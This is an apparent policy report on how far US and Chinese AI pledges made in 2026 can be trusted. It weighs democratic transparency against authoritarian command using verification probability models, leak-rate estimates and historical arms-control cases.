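# Democratic Transparency and Authoritarian Control as Reasons to Trust AI Pledges

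## The pledges, the firms and the two arguments

An AI pledge is a government's promise to another government that it, and the firms under its jurisdiction, will keep to some limit or rule on artificial intelligence. The United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the most capable AI models, made several such promises to each other in 2026. Neither government can see most of what happens in the other country's laboratories, so each has to decide how far to believe the other. One common view is that a democracy's promise deserves more trust, because a free press, whistleblowers and open courts would expose a breach. Another common view is that an authoritarian state's promise deserves more trust, because the state can make its companies obey.

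### What Washington and Beijing promised in 2026

The United States and China have promised little so far. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi Jinping discussed guardrails for AI but agreed only to keep talking. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, told reporters on 19 May that the two leaders would launch a government-to-government dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House had not yet formally announced anything. When Fox News asked Trump whether there would be guardrails, he answered "That could be" and added that they are hard to put on while the two countries are competing.

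Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, describing a protocol on best practices that would keep "non-state actors" from getting powerful models. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the aim but noted that it did not seem to cover China's own military or cyber use of AI. Neither side announced a way to verify compliance, and there was little yet to verify. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected the first round of talks to settle basic terms such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

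The September promise had more content. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments published statements setting up the dialogue and, in the American wording, "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use that term. But ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, and the Chinese State Council's uses "AI" throughout. The discrepancy is small but not reassuring, since somebody may later have to interpret the text.

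The larger gap is in what the channel requires anyone to do. Two months later, public statements still did not make clear who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had announced a way to find out whether the other had failed to report an incident. A promise to report one's own accidents is especially hard to check from outside, because silence may mean that nothing happened.

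In November the two presidents met again, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue would include an exchange of methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The public learned of this from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November, not from a joint text. In the quotations that AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carried from Reuters, he first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and then of the launch of a "major military operation". These differ greatly in scope. Targeting software that picks out one vehicle would fall under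 the first but perhaps not under the other two. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

It has a precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which appeared before the September summit, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It also noted that an earlier dialogue, which opened in Geneva in May 2024, did not survive the change of administration in Washington. That dialogue lapsed without anyone violating anything, and a pledge can fail in the same way.

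None of the three promises came with inspectors, an exchange of data or any other announced means of verification. Each government must rely on its spies and satellites, and on its beliefs about the other's political system. That may be tolerable for a hotline, but it would be much less so for a promise that required a real sacrifice, such as a ceiling on the size of AI models. The main reason to ask about trust now is that promises of that kind may follow.

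### Why a promise about AI depends on companies

When Washington and Moscow limited nuclear missiles, each made promises about weapons that it owned and its own soldiers guarded. But frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are usually private businesses with investors and competitors. In the May remarks that Geopolitechs reproduced, Bessent named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three leading American developers and said of their dealings with the government that "everything has been voluntary". China's best-known developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are also companies.

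These firms produce a model through a training run, a computation on many specialised chips that can last for weeks or months. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Companies own most of the chips as well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that, across some 500 large AI computing clusters, companies' share of the total computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. Developers can also use chips that belong to someone else, even in another country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. A government that has promised to limit training runs therefore has to consider runs in foreign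 data centres owned by others.

A firm could break a national promise in ordinary ways. Bessent's protocol would have two governments agree to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. One developer with poor security could quickly undo that agreement, because nobody can recall weights once thieves have copied them. A developer could also publish the weights for commercial reasons. If the promise is to report serious incidents, a firm that hides one from its own government causes that government to break the promise unknowingly. Under a ceiling on training, a firm might split one large run across several data centres and record it as several small ones.

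Of the three promises of 2026, the Shenzhen understanding depends least on whether firms obey and most on what the two governments intend, because armed forces belong to the state. A contractor could deliver a weapon whose human approval step is a formality, but commanders would decide whether to use it that way.

### Putnam's two kinds of defection

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) is the standard treatment in political science of the difference between a government that will not keep its word and one that cannot. It describes international bargaining as a game played at two tables at once. A leader negotiates with foreigners at one table and, at the other, with the legislators, interest groups, agencies and voters at home whose consent or cooperation the deal needs to take effect. Agreements can collapse at either table. Voluntary defection, the familiar kind, occurs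 when a government reneges because it gains by doing so and no court can stop it. Involuntary defection occurs when a leader who meant the promise cannot deliver it at home.

Putnam's main case of involuntary defection was failed ratification, but he used "ratification" broadly, for any domestic decision a deal needs before it can take effect. An AI pledge is more likely to fail because firms don't implement it than because a legislature votes it down. This report therefore uses two terms to adapt his distinction between voluntary and involuntary defection to AI pledges. An ordered violation is a breach that the government directs or knowingly permits. An unauthorised violation is a breach by a firm or local body, against the government's wishes or without its knowledge.

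Because the definition includes violations that a government "knowingly permits", a ministry that learns of a forbidden training run and does nothing has committed an ordered violation, even though it gave no order. An official who suspects a violation and avoids asking about it is a borderline case that no definition will quite settle. Telling the two kinds of violation apart is harder from abroad, because an oversized training run looks the same on a satellite image whoever wanted it. A government that has cheated deliberately therefore has a strong incentive to blame a reckless company.

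That excuse works better for some countries than for others. Putnam noted that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able than a democracy's to cite domestic pressure as a reason for refusing a bad deal. By the same reasoning, a government that tightly controls its companies will struggle to persuade anyone that one of them acted outside its control. A foreign rival can then treat almost any breach it discovers as deliberate, which makes its accusations clearer and possibly more dangerous.

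### The argument from openness

Training a frontier model takes hundreds of skilled employees, large purchases of chips, and enough electricity that a utility has to plan for it. In an open country, anyone involved can go to a reporter, a regulator or a court, and the government has no dependable way to stop them all. A foreign rival can then learn of a violation by reading the newspapers. Because officials and executives know this, they have less reason to cheat. The argument is strongest for violations the government itself orders, since it would not report those.

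Transparency here means the flow of information out of a country through its press, insiders, courts, legislature and public records, whether or not the government wants it. Arms control specialists use a narrower term, societal verification, for cases where citizens and employees, rather than inspectors or spies, detect and report treaty violations.

The idea goes back to the first years of nuclear weapons. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had advised the Allied bomb project, wrote an open letter to the United Nations in June 1950. He had been making his case privately since 1944, when he told President Franklin Roosevelt that controlling the new weapon would require nations to share information and be open about their industrial efforts, including military preparations. By 1950 he had broadened this into a call for an "open world", in which free access to information would let nations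 trust one another. The Korean War began about two weeks after the letter, and neither bloc took up the proposal.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and then became a dissident, went further in his 1975 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights*. He said that disarmament and international security were inconceivable without an open society, meaning one whose members are free to learn, publish, travel and leave. His wife, Yelena Bonner, read the lecture in Oslo because the Soviet authorities had refused to let him travel.

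Bohr wanted governments to open up to each other by agreement, but a government could later withdraw. Sakharov wanted citizens to hold rights against their own government, so that information would get out even when officials didn't want it to. The modern argument for trusting democracies descends from Sakharov's version. Sakharov's word "inconceivable" was too strong, however. Three years before the lecture, the United States had signed its first agreement limiting strategic arms with a thoroughly closed Soviet Union, and it relied on satellites to detect cheating. The more modest claim that openness helps most where satellites are least useful still holds. Software is a good candidate, since an analyst can learn very little about the computation inside a data centre from a photograph of its roof.

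### The argument from command

The rival argument starts from the companies' incentives. A frontier developer that stays under a limit while its competitors exceed it may lose customers, staff and investors, so every firm will be tempted to go as far as the rules allow, and some will break them. A government's promise is then worth only as much as its command, meaning its practical ability to make firms do or stop something, as distinct from its legal power on paper. A state that can summon a chief executive in the morning and have a project halted by evening controls whether its promise is kept, while one that must first pass a law and then defend it for years against well-funded lawsuits depends on other people.

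Putnam's framework lends this argument some support. He argued that leaders with more freedom from domestic groups can carry through a wider range of deals at home and are less likely to defect involuntarily. The argument also appeals to negotiators, who would rather bargain with one party that can deliver than with a dozen that might not. But it only addresses whether the government can keep its word, and gives a rival no reason to think that it wants to.

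### Finding violations and preventing them

Suppose both governments promise that no company will carry out a training run above a certain size. In a country with great transparency and weak command over its firms, an ambitious firm may well try one anyway, and the government may be slow to stop it. But employees will know, some of them will probably talk, and the other country will hear about it. In a country with strong command and little transparency, the firm probably will not dare. But if the leadership decides that the run should go ahead, it can use the same authority that held the firm back to push it forward and keep its employees quiet.

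Transparency thus mainly affects the detection probability, the chance that the rival learns of a violation if one is happening. Command mainly affects how often unauthorised violations happen. These effects overlap, because fear of exposure deters some breaches and a free press can alert a government to what its own firms are doing. A state with strong command will usually learn a good deal about its companies too, but it does not need to tell a foreign rival what it learns.

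The rival ultimately wants to estimate the discount, which is the probability it assigns to the pledge being broken without its knowledge. This is roughly the chance of a violation multiplied by the chance that the rival misses it, so a country can earn a low discount by making either one unlikely. A pledge with a low discount can still have little value. If a country's firms ignore a limit openly and newspapers around the world report it, the discount is close to zero because nothing is hidden, but the limit has failed. The rival gains only a warning, which it can use to protest or to stop complying itself.

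Real countries lie between these cases. Chinese companies do not obey every instruction, some information escapes Chinese censorship, and the American government can both keep secrets and compel firms when it is determined to. Still, the worries that observers on each side voiced in 2026 fit the division fairly well. The Council on Foreign Relations was uneasy about what the Chinese state itself might do with AI, a worry that Beijing's control of its companies does not address. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said, in remarks carried by ThePrint, that Chinese officials have expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models sufficiently.

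## Calculating the discount on a pledge

Four probabilities are enough for a first estimate of the discount. Let a be the probability of an ordered violation and b the probability of an unauthorised one. Let d_a and d_b be the probabilities that the rival detects each kind within a given period, such as a year, if it is happening. Command mostly lowers b, and transparency mostly raises d_a and d_b. Estimating a largely requires judging the government's intentions.

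### What a rival can infer from silence

At signing, detection has had no time to work. The pledge holds only if neither kind of violation occurs, and if the two are independent the probability of that is (1 − a)(1 − b). The discount is what remains:

discount at signing = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose that a year passes and the rival detects no cheating. That is also evidence, so the rival can update its estimate of how likely cheating is. It can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. O'Neill (1991) explained in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that belief in a treaty partner's guilt should depend on how likely cheating seemed beforehand and how much more probable the evidence would be if the partner had cheated than if it had complied.

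Take ordered violations alone. Silence can arise because the government complied, which has probability 1 − a, or because it cheated and the rival missed it, which has probability a(1 − d_a). Together these come to 1 − a·d_a. The probability of compliance, given silence, is the first possibility's share of that total, or (1 − a)/(1 − a·d_a). The same reasoning applies to unauthorised violations. Multiplying the two results gives the chance that the pledge is intact, and so:

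discount after silence = 1 − [(1 − a)/(1 − a·d_a)] · [(1 − b)/(1 − b·d_b)]

The rougher estimate in the previous section is the chance of a violation times the chance of missing it. It leaves out the division, which matters because the rival already knows that it has heard nothing. If d_a is zero, silence is uninformative and the first bracket stays at 1 − a. If d_a is one, silence proves that the government has ordered no violation.

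### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. An open state and a controlled state each have a 10 per cent chance of ordering a violation (a). The open state's firms are harder to restrain, so b is 20 per cent there and 5 per cent in the controlled state. But the rival would detect 60 per cent of ordered violations and 70 per cent of unauthorised ones in the open state, compared with 20 and 30 per cent in the controlled state. The last row of the table doubles the controlled state's a to 20 per cent.

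| | At signing | After one silent year | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open state | 28.0% | 10.9% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Controlled state | 14.5% | 11.4% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Controlled state, a = 20% | 24.0% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 12.9% |

The calculations for the second and third years assume that any violation began at the start and continues, and that the rival has an independent chance of finding it each year.

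Authoritarian control helps most at signing, when the controlled state's discount is about half the open state's. That advantage is gone after one year in which the rival detects nothing, and after three such years the open state's discount is a fifth of the controlled state's. The rival learns little from detecting nothing in the controlled state, because it would expect that in almost any case. In the first year, its chance of detecting something is only 3.5 per cent there, against 19 per cent in the open state. Because of that 19 per cent chance, the open state may not get the low discounts in the table, which apply only if the rival detects nothing.

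Suspected intent can outweigh both command and transparency. At signing, the controlled state keeps its advantage unless the rival puts the controlled state's a above about 24 per cent. After one silent year, it keeps the advantage only if its a is below about 9.4 per cent, slightly less than the open state's a. Openness also doesn't offset strong signs that a government intends to cheat. If the open state's a were 30 per cent, its discount after a silent year would be 20.6 per cent, well above the controlled state's original 11.4 per cent.

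The later columns would change if new temptations to break the pledge arose over time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) accounts for this in secret nuclear programmes by multiplying the rate of new attempts by the chance of missing each one, then adding up the results over a planning period. If new violations of an AI pledge can begin every year, the discount levels off above zero, at the point where the risk added each year equals the risk removed by another year without a detected violation.

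### When the prospect of detection deters

So far a has been a fixed number, but a government that expects to be found out has less reason to cheat. Suppose it gains G from undetected cheating and loses L if the rival catches it, both measured against complying. Cheating has an expected value of (1 − d)G − dL, where d is the detection probability. This is positive, and cheating pays, only if

d < G/(G + L)

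If the gain and the loss are equal, a detection probability above 50 per cent deters. If the loss is three times the gain, a probability above 25 per cent is enough.

The result is an old one from the theory of inspection games, which model an inspector and a party that may want to break a rule. Mathematicians first studied these games seriously in the early 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, when the US and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether a nuclear test ban should allow seven on-site inspections a year or three. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derived the same threshold for a state under an arms control treaty. He also derived a version for Munich's public transport, where a passenger who thinks only of money will buy a ticket if the chance of an inspection exceeds the fare divided by the fine. Avenhaus and Canty's *Compliance Quantified*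 developed the wider approach, which combines the statistics of imperfect measurement with the strategic behaviour of the inspected party.

A rival rarely knows G and L for a foreign government. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) therefore assigns probabilities to three types of partner: those that violate whatever the risk, those that comply whatever the temptation, and those that comply only if verification is good enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival judges both the open and the controlled government 5 per cent likely to be a committed violator and 15 per cent likely to be deterrable, and that G equals L for the deterrable type. Detection at 60 per cent deters that type in the open state, so a falls to 5 per cent. Detection at 20 per cent doesn't deter it in the controlled state, so a is 20 per cent. With the firms unchanged, both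 discounts are 24 per cent at signing. After a silent year, the discount is 8.9 per cent for the open state and 19.6 per cent for the controlled one.

So transparency can help from the first day, before any silence has accumulated, and in this example it cancels the whole advantage of command. But the result depends on where the threshold falls. Even a 20 per cent chance of detection would deter cheating if the loss from being caught were more than four times the gain from cheating, while a 60 per cent chance would not if the loss were less than two-thirds of the gain.

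A firm weighs the same inequality, but it worries most about detection by its own government. L is then whatever that government can do to the firm, which is how command lowers b.

A rival cannot estimate the likelihood of cheating separately from the quality of verification, because the first depends on the second. In one of O'Neill's numerical examples, the probability of cheating falls from 53 to 12 per cent when an observer replaces a test that flags 30 per cent of violations with one that flags 76 per cent and raises fewer false alarms. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, also tied the likelihood of cheating to verification capability and derived several paradoxes, including that a country will use a better verification technology less often. This paradox applies less to transparency, because reporters and employees do not wait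 for a foreign government to decide that an inspection is worthwhile.

### Unequal harm and the least-watched route

The formula counts every violation as equally bad, but a state programme to build a model far above an agreed ceiling could matter much more than a firm's slight overrun. Suppose an ordered violation does five times the harm of an unauthorised one. After one silent year, the two discounts in the first example are nearly equal, at 10.9 and 11.4 per cent, but expected harm is more than 50 per cent higher in the controlled state because ordered violations make up most of its remaining risk. At signing, the controlled state still has the lower expected harm, though its advantage is smaller than when all violations count equally. Unauthorised violations could also be more harmful than ordered ones. For example, a careless company that lets thieves copy a dangerous model may do more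 damage than a government that exceeds a ceiling and keeps the resulting model under guard.

Larger violations should be easier to find, which offsets some of this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an open-research analysis which showed that a facility with the power of about 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, can be detected. The analysis did not establish how small a facility must be to escape detection.

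*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational violator will take the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so a verification system's overall detection probability is roughly that of its weakest part. This is a serious problem for the argument from openness, because a democratic government that decided to break a pledge would be unlikely to do it through a company whose engineers might talk if it could use a classified programme instead. If that lowered d_a in the open state from 60 to 20 per cent, its discount after one silent year would be 14.6 per cent, worse than the controlled state's. The formula should therefore use the detection probability on the route a government would actually choose, which may be far lower than the country's general openness suggests.

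### Violations and silences that go together

The two kinds of violation may not be independent. A government that means to cheat has little reason to police its firms, so ordered and unauthorised violations could tend to occur together. For given values of a and b, this overlap lowers the chance of at least one violation. In the first example, the open state's discount at signing would be 20 per cent if the overlap were as large as possible and 30 per cent if the two never coincided. The controlled state's would range from 10 to 15 per cent, so the open state's discount at signing is larger whatever the overlap. If the two kinds of violation do tend to occur together, a rival that catches a firm cheating should also become more suspicious of the government.

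Dependence between one year's silence and the next weakens the evidence more. The table was based on a rival that knew its own detection probability. Suppose instead that the rival gives an ordered violation a 10 per cent probability and thinks its sources are equally likely to have a 60 per cent chance of catching one each year or no chance at all. If the rival knew that the chance was exactly the average, 30 per cent, three silent years would cut the probability of an ordered violation to 3.7 per cent. With the uncertainty, they cut it only to 5.6 per cent, and no length of silence can bring it below about 5.3 per cent, because sources that never catch violations would also produce a long silence.

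This applies to any country, but most of all to one where outsiders have seldom been able to compare leaks with what was actually happening. An open country's past scandals at least show that its press can expose some kinds of secret. We need evidence, not just the formula, to know how often insiders and reporters do so.

### False alarms

A detection probability alone doesn't fully describe a source of information. O'Neill gave the absurd case of an observer who declares a violation whatever the evidence, and so never misses one. He complained that American officials nonetheless rated verification only by its detection probability. In 1979, Defense Secretary Harold Brown described a scale on which a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detection meant "high confidence" and 10 to 50 per cent meant "low". On that scale, both figures for the controlled state in the example would rate as low.

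Suppose that in any year there is a 10 per cent chance of a convincing but false report that some firm has broken the pledge. In the open state, where b is 20 per cent and the rival would hear of 70 per cent of real violations, the probability that a violation has happened, given a report, is 64 per cent. In the controlled state, where those figures are 5 and 30 per cent, the probability is only 14 per cent. A rival that treated every report from the controlled state as proof would usually be wrong, at least about its firms. Silence is also slightly weaker evidence of compliance, because even a compliant country will sometimes be falsely reported.

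Better monitoring doesn't necessarily make a guilty reading more conclusive. When O'Neill's observer switched from a poor test to a better one, its confidence in cheating after a guilty reading fell from 63 to 50 per cent. The better test was more accurate, but it also made cheating less likely in the first place. O'Neill also found a case in which a better test slightly raised the probability of cheating, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. With that test, it paid the observer to be more cautious. The other side took some advantage of this caution, but the observer made far fewer false accusations and was still better off.

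False alarms weaken deterrence as well, because a government that may be punished while complying gains less from complying. If a false accusation has probability φ and costs an innocent government F, Avenhaus's condition for compliance becomes

d > (G + φF)/(G + L)

If gains and losses are equal, a 20 per cent chance of a false accusation that causes half the loss of a true one raises the threshold from 50 to 55 per cent.

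Avenhaus and O'Neill disagree about whether an observer can adjust this risk to its advantage. In Avenhaus's version, the inspector credibly announces in advance what false alarm rate it will accept, and the other state then complies. O'Neill doubted that governments can bind themselves this way, since they would sometimes have to denounce a partner they believed innocent and lose a treaty they wanted to keep. His objection seems right for AI pledges that have no inspectorate and no agreed standard of proof. Newspapers and courts choose their own standards, and the rival can choose only how to react to what they publish.

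### Detection that comes too late

Accurate news of a violation can come too late to be useful. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. He argues that if monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have provided information but no warning. Late discovery is a bigger problem for a ceiling on training than for a promise to report incidents, because disclosing an incident late may still help to contain the damage.

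In Weissenberger's model, if every partner either would comply anyway or can be deterred from violating, giving up verification altogether can be the best policy only when challenging a violation leaves the observer no better off than letting it pass. That condition is rare for missiles, which a country can dismantle, but could be common for model weights.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a deadline to the deterrence threshold. Two powers pause frontier development, and each must discover a secret advance early enough to restart its own programme before it loses its position. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5 and an open race 1.0. The gain from cheating undetected (G) is therefore 0.7, the loss from being caught in time (L) is 1.5, and the threshold, G/(G + L), is about 32 per cent. A roughly one-in-three chance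 of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, so even patchy monitoring could work. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. A power that fears its rival will cheat regardless needs much better detection than one that only has to make cheating unprofitable.

The deadline also gets tighter during the pause, because computing power keeps growing and a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's example, the leading country has 12 months to respond to an advance that begins on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it begins two years in. Monitoring with a 32 per cent chance of producing a finding in 12 months would have about a 17 per cent chance in 5.7 months. More monitoring can compensate for this, but after about 19 months the amount needed costs more than the agreement is worth to either side.

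The d in the deterrence threshold should therefore be the chance of timely detection, which may be much lower than the chance that the truth eventually comes out. If an engineer resigns and tells a reporter about a forbidden run a year later, the disclosure comes too late to stop that run, though the risk of such disclosures may deter a government that worries about its reputation. The rival spends almost nothing to benefit from another country's transparency, so Gan's limit on monitoring budgets matters less here. But the rival can't make that country's employees speak sooner as the time to respond gets shorter.

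## Insiders and the press as detectors

Six things must happen for an insider's knowledge of a violation to reach a foreign government through the press. An employee must learn of the work, recognise that it breaks the pledge and find someone to tell. That person must believe the employee, a news organisation must publish the story, and the foreign government must read it as evidence of a violation. If each step had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, only about 26 per cent of attempts would succeed. A large project improves the odds because any of its thousands of employees might speak. But extra employees help less with the later steps, since an editor who doubts one engineer may doubt the next for the same reason.

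### Inspection by the people

The best-known early proposal for using citizens as detectors is "inspection by the people", from Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958). Melman had led a study of how a country might build missiles in secret, which found gaps in the methods that relied on watching factories, fuel and other physical things. He responded that no government could produce a few hundred large missiles without many thousands of workers, and that a single defector would be enough to reveal the effort. He wanted a disarmament treaty to make reporting violations every citizen's duty and to have an international inspectorate protect those who did. The inspectors would constantly post test letters to their own address to check that mail was getting through without tampering.

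Melman also had pollsters ask people in six countries whether they would report someone in their own country who was secretly making forbidden weapons. The share who said yes ranged from 50 per cent in Britain to 83 per cent in Japan, with 80 per cent in the United States. Scientists and engineers were more willing than other people. Melman reasonably thought that half these proportions would still provide massive support, but the respondents risked nothing by saying yes. The question also assumed a world inspectorate with a local office to report to, and nobody has built such an inspectorate for AI.

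Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 on grounds of conscience, revived the idea after the Cold War. Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, used the term for any monitoring of a treaty that did not depend on technology. He wanted citizens to make reports, and scientists' organisations to notice when colleagues with relevant skills changed jobs or stopped publishing. A foreign government can do some of this itself. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British work on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the work had probably become secret.

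Melman and Rotblat both expected less from citizens of undemocratic states, and the poll covered no such states. Melman thought inspection in the Soviet bloc would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectorate. Rotblat was a little more hopeful, because an inspectorate needs only a few genuine reports to start an investigation.

### How many people know, and how many of them talk

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offered a formula for how long a secret should last. He wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have come to light by now. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a probability p of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

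φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as a steady rate, which makes the probability of exposure within t years

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that had come out. They were PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved for p. The lowest value was about four leaks per million insiders a year, for PRISM, and the highest was about 245 per million, for the FBI case. He used the lowest in his calculations to be generous to the conspirators.

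For secret AI projects of three sizes, these values give very different chances of exposure within three years.

| People who know | Lowest leak rate | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 43% | 95% |

At the lowest leak rate, a government could run a 500-person project with almost no risk of a leak. For a project of 5,000 people, Grimes's lowest and highest rates imply an annual chance of between 2 and 51 per cent, so the 60 per cent annual chance of exposing an ordered violation that the previous section's worked example gave the open state now looks optimistic. If the loss from exposure is three times the gain from cheating, deterrence requires an annual chance of 25 per cent. To reach that, a project would need about 83,000 insiders at the lowest leak rate and about 1,400 at the highest.

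Neither leak rate deserves much confidence. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that three examples are far too few and that the headcounts are guesses. The second objection is more damaging. Grimes counted both the NSA and FBI secrets as lasting six years, so the sixty-fold gap between their leak rates comes entirely from his assumption that 30,000 people, the NSA's whole workforce, knew about PRISM, while 500 knew about the forensic tests. Robbins thought PRISM might have involved hundreds of people or even tens. If 300 people knew, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher.

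An objection in the other direction is that a sample made up only of exposed secrets will make leaks look too common. Hagen (2022) stressed in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the secrets that never came out. Grimes acknowledged this bias but thought his large headcounts more than made up for it. He may be right, but there are no data to settle it. Hagen also objected that Grimes counted Tuskegee only from 1947, when penicillin had become a known cure, although the doctors had deceived their patients since 1932. Counting all 40 years would cut that case's leak rate from 4.2 to about 2.6 per million. Tuskegee is a strange example in any case, because the doctors published their results in medical journals throughout.

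Grimes also had to correct the mathematics. His original graph showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced φt with the sum of φ over time. This matters only when the number of insiders changes, so the results for a constant number, including those in the table above, still hold.

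The risk that a secret programme will be exposed depends heavily on how many people know about it, and for AI that number may be shrinking. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) listed 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research and ranked whistleblowers first for finding covert projects. He guessed that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute significantly to such research, but he also expected AI systems to take over much of their work. A programme that replaced 5,000 researchers with 500 and a large number of AI agents would cut its three-year risk of exposure from 6 to 0.6 per cent at the lowest leak rate. Some forbidden research would need very few people or chips to begin with. Scher cited an analysis which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations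 in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

A government can also keep most of its workers ignorant of what they are working on. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, yet the American public did not learn its purpose until August 1945, three years after the army took charge. If all of those workers had been insiders, Grimes's lowest leak rate would give a 70 per cent chance of exposure in three years. But most of them never knew what they were making, because the army told them only what their own jobs required.

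The press helped keep the bomb secret. In June 1943 the federal Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic research, and nearly all complied, although the request was voluntary. Rotblat left the project without making it public. Soviet intelligence had several sources at the Los Alamos laboratory, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, so the Soviet government knew far more about the bomb than American voters did. A peacetime AI project couldn't count on its staff to be as loyal or on editors to be as restrained, but it could limit each employee to the information their own work required, as the army did.

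### Recognising a violation

An employee who knows what a project is doing may still not know whether it breaks a promise. The best test of this is *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in The New York Times on 4 September 2001. It described three secret American projects that came close to what the Biological Weapons Convention forbids. The 1972 treaty bans the development of germ weapons but allows defensive research, which it does not define.

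In a project called Clear Vision, which began in 1997, the CIA tried to buy a small Soviet germ bomb. When the CIA couldn't get one, it built a model and tested how well the model dispersed its contents. Pentagon specialists separately assembled a germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts that anyone could buy, to find out how easily a terrorist could do the same. Both projects used harmless substitutes for germs, and the model bomb had no fuse. In a third project, which was still being planned, the Pentagon wanted a contractor to engineer a more potent strain of anthrax, first created by Russian scientists, and test it against the vaccine that American soldiers were receiving.

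Officials who knew about the bomb disagreed over whether it was legal. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House had approved it as defensive, but a State Department official argued that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model. "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," another official said. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought the research "foolish, but not illegal". But Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the administration's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation", according to Brugger (2001) in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*.

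If senior lawyers who had the facts could not agree, a laboratory technician had little chance of being sure. *United States Biodefense, International Law, and the Problem of Intent* notes a wide grey area between permitted and forbidden biological work, and the least clear cases are projects that assess a threat by imitating it. An AI laboratory that trained a model to attack computer networks in order to test defences would raise the same difficulty. The pledges of 2026 are vaguer than the 1972 treaty. Bessent described the scope of the Shenzhen understanding in three different ways, so a software contractor could hardly tell whether a targeting system breaches it. A numerical limit on training would be easier to apply, but if a company split a run across several data centres, an engineer who saw only one part might not realise that the whole run exceeded the limit.

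Some of the people responsible for overseeing the biodefence projects did not know about them either. Former officials told the Times that the Pentagon had not reported the germ factory to the White House, and that nobody had ever briefed President Bill Clinton on the programmes. If the factory did break the treaty, the violation was neither clearly ordered nor clearly unauthorised, because part of the government was acting without the president's knowledge.

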